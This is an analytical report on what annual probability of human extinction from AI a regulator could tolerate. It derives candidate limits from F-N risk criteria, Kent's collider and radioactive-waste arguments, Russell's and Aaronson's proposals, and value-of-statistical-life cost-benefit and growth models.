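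| The line drops to $10^{-9}$ and ends | Hong Kong, read literally | $10^{-9}$ (1 in a billion) |
| The slope continues | $10^{-3}/N$ without an edge | $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ (1 in 8 trillion) |
| The line drops to zero | Hong Kong, read as a ban | none allowed |
| Officials review the case | US dams | no number |

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out Evans and Verlander's 1997 objection to F-N lines with a worked example. Let $F(n)$ be the plant's curve and $C(n)$ the limit. The plant's score is the highest ratio between them at any number of deaths:

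$$v = \max_{n} \frac{F(n)}{C(n)}$$

The plant is tolerable if $v$ is 1 or less. The score depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it the most.

That can produce unreasonable judgments. For example, a plant whose curve follows the limit from 1 death to 1,000 scores no worse than a plant with one possible accident at the limit, even though it has about 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

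Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious fault. Suppose the limit is $1/n$. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each scores exactly 1, so each is just tolerable. Judged together, they should be just tolerable as well, provided that the regulator adds their two allowances and uses a limit of $2/n$. But the combined scores at the two accident sizes are

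$$\frac{0.1 + 0.01}{2/10} = 0.55 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.01}{2/100} = 0.5$$

so $v$ is 0.55. The pair now appears to be comfortably within the limit, although neither system has changed. Keeping the original limit of $1/n$ for the pair doesn't solve the problem, because the score then becomes 1.1 and the pair fails (calculated here).

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose two developers are exactly at the limit set by the British line, one with a $10^{-5}$ annual probability of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people and the other with a $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ annual probability of causing extinction. If they merge and keep both allowances, their score falls to about 0.5. The merged company could then double both risks and still comply (calculated here), so the change in ownership would have doubled the permitted probability of extinction.

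Evans and Verlander would have the regulator minimise expected *disutility*, meaning the average harm from accidents. Each accident gets a weight $u(n)$ for how bad it is, and the analyst multiplies each weight by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. Totals for separate plants can then be added without contradiction. If a regulator used this method to set a limit, and tolerated a total of $U$ a year, the limit on extinction would be

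$$p \le \frac{U}{u(8 \times 10^{9})}$$

If every death counts equally, $u(n) = n$ and the total is the expected number of deaths. The HSE guidance sets the upper boundary for this total at 75,000 per million years, or 0.075 deaths a year, which matches the total for a plant whose curve follows the British line up to 1,000 deaths. Dividing 0.075 by 8 billion people gives a limit of $9.4 \times 10^{-12}$, or about 1 in 107 billion, a year. If each accident is weighted by the square of its number of deaths, and the tolerated total comes from a plant that follows the Dutch line up to 1,000 deaths, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ a year (both limits calculated here).

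These figures are about 7.5 and 13 times as high as the ones from continuing the lines. So the objection, even if correct, has little effect on the extinction limit. Choosing between $n$ and $n^2$ changes the result by more than ten orders of magnitude, and Evans and Verlander's method requires that choice just as an F-N line does.

Regulators have answered the objection mostly by making weaker claims about the lines. In 2001, HSE admitted that the method had drawbacks but found it helpful "in the absence of much else", if people used it sensibly. Its inspectors later partly adopted Evans and Verlander's position by preferring expected deaths for their judgments. One can also defend the lines as a way to pick out plants that need a closer look, which is roughly how the Dutch orienting value worked. An inconsistent screening tool does less harm than an inconsistent rule for final decisions.

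Another defence of F-N lines is that averages are also incomplete, since two plants with the same expected disutility may differ in who bears the risk and whether those people agreed to it. F-N lines don't capture these differences either, which is one reason HSE and Hong Kong also limit individual risk.

### Can the lines be continued to extinction?

The increase from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion is a factor of 8 million, or almost seven orders of magnitude, while the lines themselves cover about three orders of magnitude. HSE's criterion starts at 50 deaths, which is even further from 8 billion.

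When the line is extended this far, a small error in its slope produces a large error in the limit. If the correct slope through HSE's point were -1.1 instead of -1, the limit would be only 26% lower at 1,000 deaths, and an inspector might never notice the difference. At 8 billion deaths, it would be 6.6 times lower. With a slope of -2, the limit would be 20 times lower at 1,000 deaths and 160 million times lower at extinction, or about $7.8 \times 10^{-21}$ (all figures calculated here). HSE's inspectors assumed a slope that was adequate for chemical plants, but that is no evidence that the slope is right for much larger accidents.

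A principle that holds for accidents of every size could justify extending a line to 8 billion deaths, but the line being straight on logarithmic paper is not enough. For a slope of -1, an obvious candidate is that each death matters equally, however many others die at the same time. Anyone who believes this can extend the British or Hong Kong line that far, because the calculation is then the same as the expected-deaths reading. The regulators may not have believed it, though. Hong Kong's cut-off suggests that its planners didn't, at least for accidents with more than 1,000 deaths.

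A slope of -2 is justified only if deaths matter more when they happen together. The Dutch reason was that accidents with many deaths disrupt society. HSE describes a wider reaction to accidents that includes public outcry, political consequences and loss of confidence in the regulator. These effects all require survivors, so while they may explain why an explosion that kills 500 people is worse than 500 separate deaths, they can't explain why extinction would be worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

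The loss of all future generations might explain it, and could even support a slope steeper than -2. HSE recognises the fear of irreversible harm to future generations as a societal concern, but notes that there is no agreement on how much weight to give it. An argument for a steep line at extinction therefore has to be based on the harm of extinction itself, and the slope of a line for chemical works does not support it.

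Regulators can also reduce the societal risk from a hazardous site by keeping people away from it. In Hong Kong, officials can rezone nearby land, stop public housing projects, or move buildings and tanks further apart. A plant that fails the F-N test may pass after such changes even if it is no less likely to explode. An extinction risk exposes everyone, so an AI developer can meet the limit only by lowering the probability.

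The graphs set some limits on extinction without any extrapolation. Extinction is one of the accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, so its probability can't exceed the limit for all such accidents together. That limit is $10^{-5}$ a year on the British line, $10^{-6}$ on the American one, and $10^{-9}$ on the Dutch line and at the bottom of Hong Kong's cut-off. HSE's original point, without the assumed slope, gives a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, which is weaker than HSE's limit on individual risk.

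Someone who accepts one of these lines for a chemical plant or a dam, and thinks extinction is at least as bad as 1,000 deaths, has little reason to reject the corresponding ceiling for AI. Lowering that ceiling from 1 in a billion to 1 in 8 trillion or 1 in 64 sextillion requires a further judgment, which none of these regulators had to make, about how much worse extinction is than 1,000 deaths.

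## Limits proposed for extinction itself

A few scientists have directly proposed a tolerable probability of human extinction, usually because someone had asked whether their own work might cause it. Their limits range from 2% for a single gamble to less than 1 in $10^{22}$ a year. The physicist Adrian Kent proposed the lowest limit and gave the most detailed argument.

### Compton's three in a million

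During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone on Earth. Arthur Compton, who led another part of the bomb project, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance of this. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project went on, according to Buck's 1959 account, which is quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

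Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that any such probability had existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. The Los Alamos analysis by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gives physical arguments against a runaway reaction, but doesn't give a probability or any basis for calculating one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large.

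So the estimate was probably worthless, but the limit may have been genuine. Compton lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and was still lecturing in the month before he died, but he never disputed the article. Both Kent and AI Impacts infer that he had been prepared to accept a risk of that size.

Compton's limit of three in a million applied to the whole project, not to each year. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. With today's population it would allow 24,000 (calculated here). He was weighing this risk against the possibility that Germany would get the bomb first, yet he also told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The two statements are compatible only if he considered a three-in-a-million chance negligible. Many people treat risks that small to their own lives as negligible,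 and AI Impacts compares the figure to the risk of a single skydiving jump. But skydivers choose to take that risk, whereas the public did not learn about the risk of ignition until many years after the war.

### What the collider physicists called safe

In 1999, the press asked whether a new accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), could destroy the Earth. Physicists paid most attention to the *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract atomic nuclei and fuse with them, and if it kept growing it would eventually consume the planet. There were convincing theoretical reasons to think the collider could not make one.

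Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the risk at the request of Brookhaven's director, used the survival of the Moon as evidence. Dar and colleagues, writing for the European laboratory CERN, used the number of exploding stars, because strangelets that drifted into stars should set off extra explosions. Each group calculated how high the risk from RHIC could be without contradicting these observations.

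| Bound | Probability over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, first version, most favourable assumptions | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1.2 |
| Busza and colleagues, first version, most cautious assumptions | $10^{-4}$ | 600,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, revised, most favourable assumptions | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.12 |
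| Busza and colleagues, revised, most cautious assumptions | $10^{-5}$ | 60,000 |

Kent published the figures of 120 and 60,000 deaths, and the others come from the same multiplication (calculated here).

Dar and colleagues called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a risk of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ a year adds up to one expected catastrophe over that time, or a 63% chance of at least one (calculated here). Busza and colleagues wrote in their first version that Dar's bound was $10^{8}$ times lower than safety required. Taken literally, this implies that a risk of 0.2 a year would be safe, which is an average of one catastrophe every five years. They also described their own weaker bounds, including 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

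After Kent objected, Busza and colleagues withdrew these reassurances. In their revised version, they did not try to specify an acceptable risk and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get the authorisation renewed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

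How could competent physicists have called 1 in 10,000 comfortable? Kent later guessed at the mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that RHIC destroys the Earth. On the most cautious assumptions in the first version, cosmic rays would have made about $10^{4}p$ dangerous strangelets on the Moon so far, and the chance that the Moon survived them all is

$$e^{-10^{4}p}$$

If $p$ were close to 1, the Moon's chance of surviving would be about $e^{-10{,}000}$, so its survival rules out near-certain doom. But if $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and its survival is unsurprising. The physicists may have seen the first number and assumed it also ruled out smaller risks.

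The bounds also depend on assumptions about particles that nobody has seen. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways they could fail. For example, strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Almost all of those made in space would then decay before reaching a star, while one made at Brookhaven would have time to destroy the Earth. Kent was playing devil's advocate and did not think this likely. He argued that anyone who relies on a bound of 2 in 100 million has to be at least that confident in every assumption behind it. The same requirement would apply to a developer who claimed to have shown that extinction from AI was less likely than 1 in 100 million.

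### Kent's expected-deaths test

The figures in the table are upper bounds, and the true risk from RHIC may well have been zero. Kent judges a bound by supposing that the risk is exactly that high and asking whether one would still run the collider. To answer, he multiplies the probability by the number of people who would die, which gives 120 expected deaths for Dar's bound.

He needs two premises to treat this as equivalent to 120 actual deaths. The first is risk aversion, which means that a gamble is at least as bad as the average of its outcomes. Kent's other premise is that the cost of deaths to society rises at least in proportion to their number, so that the cost per death never falls as the toll grows. If $C(n)$ is the cost of $n$ deaths, a probability $p$ of killing $N$ people is at least as bad as $p\,C(N)$ by the first premise, and by the second

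$$p\,C(N) \ge C(pN)$$

A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is therefore at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought the government would clearly never have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists might learn from it. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of certain deaths at about ten or fewer.

The argument applies even to a regulator who simply counts deaths, as HSE's inspectors came to prefer, and gives no extra weight to large disasters. Such a regulator satisfies both premises, with "exactly as bad" in place of "at least as bad". Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say that each death matters less when more people die, or that society should prefer gambling with lives to losing the same number for certain.

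Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication is a sound test of whether the bound is low enough to be reassuring, though his objection would be fair if anyone had offered the result, 120 deaths, as a forecast of how many people RHIC would kill.

With today's population, ten deaths would correspond to an extinction probability of

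$$p \le \frac{10}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 1.25 \times 10^{-9}$$

for the whole experiment, or about 1 in 8 billion for each of its ten years (calculated here). To call the risk negligible, Kent requires the expected number of deaths to be well below one, which makes the limit at least ten times lower.

### From radioactive waste to $10^{-15}$

Kent also wanted a limit that didn't depend on guesses about public opinion, and took one from British policy on burying solid radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site to stay below $10^{-5}$ a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below $10^{-6}$. These figures applied to the people most at risk because of where they lived or what they did, typically a group of a few to a few hundred.

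Kent summarises the policy as forbidding a risk of more than $10^{-6}$ a year of killing about 5 people. The expected-deaths reading then gives

$$p \le \frac{5 \times 10^{-6}}{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-16}$$

or about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion a year (calculated here). Kent used a population of 6 billion and rounded the answer to $10^{-15}$. Because of risk aversion, he thinks the probability should be much lower than this.

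He describes his assumptions as highly tolerant of risk because they give no weight to future generations and no extra weight to large disasters. Two of his other choices were strict. He started from $10^{-6}$, the point at which the board let operators stop looking for improvements. Starting from the board's firm limit of $10^{-5}$ would make the allowed extinction probability ten times higher. He also assumed that an accident would kill a group of 5 people. If it killed 300, the same policy would allow an extinction probability 60 times higher than his, about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ (calculated here).

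A deeper objection, the one about villages and cities from the cancer benchmarks, is that the board seems to have been limiting the risk to each person, not the number of deaths. In Kent's account, it set the same figures for a group of five as for a group of several hundred. If the policy limits individual risk, it gives an extinction limit of $10^{-6}$, more than a billion times higher than Kent's. His derivation assumes that the board would have objected to more deaths in proportion to their number. That is a reasonable guess about most regulators, but the waste policy alone doesn't establish it.

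### Future generations and $10^{-22}$

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. To include them, Kent assumes that humanity could last for the billion years that the Earth has left, with a population of about 10 billion and lives of about 100 years. The number of lives at stake is then

$$\frac{10^{10} \times 10^{9}}{10^{2}} = 10^{17}$$

or 10 million times the number alive at any moment. Dividing the earlier limit by 10 million gives $10^{-22}$ a year.

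By coincidence, this is close to the $1.6 \times 10^{-23}$ from extending the Dutch line for chemical plants. Unlike the Dutch slope, Kent's factor of 10 million has a justification that applies to extinction.

The reason is open to dispute. Kent points out that the radiological board wanted people at any time in the future to be protected at least as well as people are now. This supports giving future people's lives equal weight, but the board was thinking of people who will exist and might fall ill because of buried waste, whereas extinction would leave nobody to fall ill. Kent acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the loss falls both on the future generations who never exist and on us, because we lose our descendants. He proposes that readers who are unsure ask themselves whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving a habitable planet. Those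 who answer no can ignore the factor of 10 million.

Another problem for those who answer yes is that the limit depends almost entirely on how many future people they assume. AI Impacts cites an analysis in which between $10^{13}$ and $10^{54}$ people might still live. Combined with Kent's waste policy, those figures give limits of $5 \times 10^{-19}$ and $5 \times 10^{-60}$ a year. If humanity faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year from other causes, it can expect to last about 10,000 more years, the number of future lives falls to about 800 billion, and the limit rises to $6 \times 10^{-18}$ (all calculated here). Under this method, AI developers may therefore take more risk when other dangers are greater, because extinction would cut off fewer future lives.

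### Kent's replies to his critics

Critics could object that Kent counts the possible harm from a risk and ignores the benefits of taking it, and he accepts this in part. The objection doesn't affect his test with 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for RHIC have already taken its benefits into account. It does affect the limits of $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-22}$, because the chance that basic research leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives could easily be higher than 1 in $10^{15}$. Research could also lead to new dangers, so the net effect is hard to judge. Kent insists only that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible.

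This concession is important for AI. An AI system that reduced the yearly risk of extinction from pandemics by even 1 in a billion would prevent a million times as much risk as Kent's limit of $10^{-15}$ allows it to create.

Others told Kent that his limits were utopian and would halt many human activities. He replied that waste regulators already use $10^{-6}$, and that physicists could have lowered the bounds for RHIC substantially by doing more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. He would reconsider the policy if nobody could apply it consistently, but he wanted to see specific examples first. His answer is more convincing for a collider than for AI, because the physics behind the RHIC arguments stays the same from year to year, while developers keep changing what AI systems can do.

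A third group of critics observed that people don't live to maximise their life expectancy, and that a species might also reasonably accept some danger for a better life. Kent calls this "certainly arguable". He still counts only lives, because people agree more widely on their value than on any alternative measure.

### The asteroid test

Kent spends longest on the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks we already face. People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a version of this argument that Kent calls the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might not kill everybody, so the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids is between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about $10^{-9}$ a year or, in a more cautious version, far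 below that.

Dar's main bound comes to $2 \times 10^{-9}$ a year, which would narrowly exceed the limit. A risk exactly at the limit would cause 8 expected deaths a year at today's population, or 80 over RHIC's ten years (calculated here). That total is eight times what Kent thought most people would accept.

Kent's main objection is that the existence of one danger doesn't justify creating another. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He adds that the asteroid risk isn't unavoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

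The first of these objections proves less than Kent suggests. The NRC's 0.1% rule also compares a new risk with existing ones, but it does so to judge how much added danger people would notice or care about, not to excuse the new risk. That reasoning supports the cautious version of the asteroid test. With the same 0.1%, the limit would be $10^{-12}$ a year (calculated here), a thousand times stricter than the ordinary version but a thousand times more lenient than the limit Kent derives from radioactive waste.

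Kent didn't dismiss the test outright, because many thoughtful people he had spoken to found it reasonable. He objected most to scientists choosing whichever criterion their experiment happened to meet. He wanted society to agree on acceptable risks well before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it.

### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed a limit specifically for AI in an interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

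His conclusion implies an estimate of the present risk, which one can recover by multiplying:

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{5} = 10^{-9} \times 10^{6} = 10^{-3}$$

This is 1 in 1,000 a year (calculated here), which is low compared with the estimates of 10% to 25% that the same article attributes to Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. At that rate, the total risk would reach 10% after about 105 years and 25% after about 290 years (calculated here).

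**The severity factor.** Russell makes extinction only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, and the number of deaths can't justify so small a factor. According to Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell himself puts the toll of Chernobyl at about 4,000 lives. Extinction would kill 2 million times as many people. The expected-deaths reading of his own meltdown figure is

$$p \le \frac{10^{-7} \times 4{,}000}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 5 \times 10^{-14}$$

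or 1 in 20 trillion a year. Conversely, a factor of 10 to 100 treats extinction as if it were about as bad as an accident that kills 40,000 to 400,000 people. As an F-N line, it would have a slope between -0.16 and -0.32 (all calculated here), much flatter than the -1 of a regulator who only counts deaths.

The factor makes more sense as a limit on individual risk. By the NRC's figures, extinction would have to be about 200 times rarer than a meltdown to pose the same risk to a plant's neighbours. That gives a limit of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ a year (calculated here), just below Russell's range. One can also read his range as a minimum demand, since he says that the chance "has got to be" that low. If AI is 100,000 times too dangerous by a lenient standard, a stricter one would strengthen his case.

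Russell starts from a meltdown limit of 1 in 10 million a year, which is much stricter than the official targets for core damage of 1 in 10,000 a year for existing American plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. Applying his severity factor to the target for existing plants would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year (calculated here). Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he attributed the 1 in 10 million to European nuclear plants. The nearest British equivalent is ONR's lower figure for accidents that kill 100 or more people, but that is an objective, not a requirement, and most meltdowns would not kill that many.

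Russell gave other figures at a conference in Munich. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that he put the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million a year and gave 1 in 100 million for extinction. The meltdown figure was ten times higher than in Whitworth's interview, but the extinction figure stayed at the upper end of his range. This suggests that the extinction figure isn't derived from the meltdown figure.

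His testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman points to another source. In December 2025, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on", and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. This is the asteroid test again, and Kent's objections apply. Russell's number matches the frequency of impacts by 10-kilometre asteroids. Kent's version is up to ten times lower because it allows that some people might survive.

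The size of the gap between the limit and the present risk also varies.

| Occasion | Extinction limit a year | Stated gap | Implied present risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth's interview | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to a million | 0.1% |
| Munich, reported by Koch | 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 10% |
| New Delhi, reported by Mint | none given; 1 in 100 million assumed | 10 to 50 million | 10% to 50% |

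The last column was calculated here. In Munich, Russell cited company heads who put the risk at close to 1 in 10, and in New Delhi he cited engineers who put it at 60% or 70%. Those are chances that AI ever causes the catastrophe, or does so over some unstated period, but he mistakenly compares them with a limit for a single year. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1% a year and would exceed the limit by a factor of about a million instead of 10 million (calculated here). The developers would still be far above the limit.

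He also sometimes proposes limiting an event other than extinction. Koch describes him asking developers to prove, before they deploy a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a set threshold. Humans could lose control without dying out, so a limit on losing control would have to be at least as high as the resulting limit on extinction. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would settle the question of severity that his factor of 10 to 100 leaves open.

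### Aaronson's 2%

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named a far higher limit. AI Impacts quotes him as writing that the extinction risk he would accept "might be as high as" 2% if humanity would learn the answers to all its greatest questions if it survived. A 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

Aaronson's limit, like Compton's, is for a single gamble, so the two are directly comparable. Aaronson's is about 6,700 times higher (calculated here). Both men were weighing extinction against something they cared about a great deal, but Compton was trying to avoid a Nazi victory, whereas Aaronson was imagining a benefit humanity has always lived without. Someone who is less curious than Aaronson, or who doubts that AI would provide the answers, has no reason to accept his 2%.

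A 2% risk spread evenly over a 70-year lifetime would be about 1 in 3,500 a year (calculated here). That is within HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, but nearly three times its limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. Almost everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe belongs to the public group.

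## Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life

HSE's tolerable limit would be the same for an AI that cured cancer as for one that only wrote advertisements, because it applies whatever the benefits. This is the main objection to fixed limits, and even Kent conceded that benefits can make a risk worth taking. Many regulators instead compare the cost of a rule with the lives it would save. American presidents have required or encouraged this since the early 1980s, according to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, and federal agencies must do it for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more. (Some laws forbid it, including the part of the Clean Air Act that covers air quality standards.)

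Under this approach, the tolerable annual probability of extinction from AI rises with AI's benefit. It is about 1 in 100,000 if AI is worth $1 trillion a year to the world, but in some economic models with much larger benefits, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable.

### The value of a statistical life

The *value of a statistical life* is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that, on average, prevent one death among them. In EPA's example, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, this would prevent one death, so the value is $10 million. Economists estimate this value from surveys, the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and what people spend on things like smoke detectors.

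The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with later updates). The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026). There is no government-wide figure. The White House's 2003 guidance does not recommend one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

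Some of this practice is now in dispute. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths its clean air rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. By May it was developing a new method, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). The same objection would apply more strongly to AI, because the estimates there are much more uncertain.

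### The break-even probability

Let $B$ be the yearly benefit of AI in money, $V$ the value of a statistical life and $N$ the world population. A yearly extinction probability $p$ has an expected cost of $pVN$, so the risk is worth taking if

$$p \le \frac{B}{V \times N}$$

With a benefit of $1 trillion a year and DOT's current figure, this gives

$$p \le \frac{10^{12}}{(1.42 \times 10^{7}) \times (8 \times 10^{9})} \approx 8.8 \times 10^{-6}$$

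or about 1 in 114,000 a year. At $13 million a life, close to DOT's figure for 2023, the limit is about 1 in 104,000 (both calculated here).

The same calculation works for one person. A benefit of $1 trillion is $125 for each person on Earth, and someone who values small risks at DOT's rate would accept an extra 1 in 114,000 chance of dying for $125. Population size cancels out, as it does in the individual reading, so this method gives no extra weight to everyone dying at once.

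The limit rises in proportion to the benefit. The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year, by the figures in Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school. If AI added that much, the limit would be 1 in 3,700 a year. A benefit of $1 trillion a year that lasted forever would be worth about $33 trillion today at a discount rate of 3%. If the danger came only once, society could accept a single risk of 1 in 3,400 for that benefit (both limits are calculated here).

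A cost-benefit analysis should count only the benefits that depend on taking the risk. If a safer system would provide most of the same benefit a year later, taking the risk only brings that benefit forward by a year. A delay that costs the world $1 trillion is worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 114,000.

### Whose lives count

The table shows how the limit changes with the value of a life and with who is included. Every row assumes a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and all the results were calculated for this report.

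| Assumption | Highest yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| DOT's value for all 8 billion people | $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 114,000) |
| Health department's low value | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ (1 in 53,000) |
| Health department's high value | $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 172,000) |
| DOT's value adjusted to world income | $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ (1 in 19,000) |
| Only Americans count, and they receive the whole benefit | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ (1 in 4,700) |
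| All future people, discounted | $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 200,000) |
| Future people as Kent counts them, undiscounted | $8.8 \times 10^{-13}$ (1 in 1.1 trillion) |

**Income.** The health department assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income as Americans get richer. The income-adjusted row applies the same rule across countries. If the average person in the world has a sixth of an American's income, the value falls to about $2.4 million. Within the United States, EPA uses one value for everybody regardless of income, and extending that practice to the world gives the unadjusted figure of 1 in 114,000.

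Using the American value would overrule a poorer person who might gladly accept a risk of 1 in 19,000 for $125 a year. Adjusting it for income avoids this, but it also makes the deaths of poor people count for less, and it is hard to defend if the $125 never reaches them. Pega, Momen and colleagues say in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026) that because these values depend on income, analysts must also examine how benefits and costs fall on different populations.

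**Nationality.** Counting only the 330 million Americans raises the limit by a factor of 24, but only because in this row they also receive the whole $1 trillion. If they received $125 each, the same as everyone else, the limit would not change. A government that ignores foreigners therefore tolerates more risk only to the extent that its own citizens get more than an equal share of the benefit per person.

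**Future people.** The discounted row assumes a constant population of 8 billion and a lifespan of 70 years for everyone. It discounts future lives at 3% a year, but also raises the value of each life by 1.117% a year, the rate the health department uses for income growth. On these assumptions, all the people who will ever be born add about 77% to the value of those alive today. Kent's count of future lives, by contrast, lowers the limit by a factor of 10 million. Most of that difference comes from discounting, since at these rates a death a century from now counts about a sixth as much as a death today.

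### Jones's models of growth and extinction

The break-even formula treats the value of a life as fixed, but if AI made people several times richer, each extra dollar would matter less to them and they would pay more to stay alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents two models that allow for this.

In the first, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year for as long as society uses it, and each year of use carries a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society chooses when to stop, and the survivors keep what they have gained. Let $g$ be the growth rate and $v$ the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

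$$\delta \times v \le g$$

Jones values a year of life for Americans at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. Society should therefore not start if the risk is above 1.7% a year (this report's calculation).

This is about 1,900 times the break-even limit of 1 in 114,000, mainly because the assumed benefit is much larger. A permanent 10% rise is worth $4,000 a year to the average American, or $160,000 over 40 years, compared with $125 in the earlier example.

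If the risk is 1% a year, society should start and continue until $v$ reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function,

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is consumption, $\bar{u}$ is a constant that makes life better than death, and $\gamma$ sets the curvature. When $\gamma$ is 1, the function becomes a logarithm. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of utility, without any upper bound. When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility can never exceed $\bar{u}$, however rich people become.

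With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before $v$ rises from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 33%. With $\gamma = 2$, consumption has to grow by only 57%, so society stops after 4.5 years with a total risk of 4%. With $\gamma = 3$, the total risk is 2%. Jones says he made up the 1% annual risk, and at 2% a year society should never start, whatever the curvature.

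In the second model, society takes a single gamble. It either forgoes AI and continues with 2% growth, or accepts a one-time probability of extinction and then enjoys the benefits if it survives. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1.01$ | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
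| $\gamma = 3$ | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

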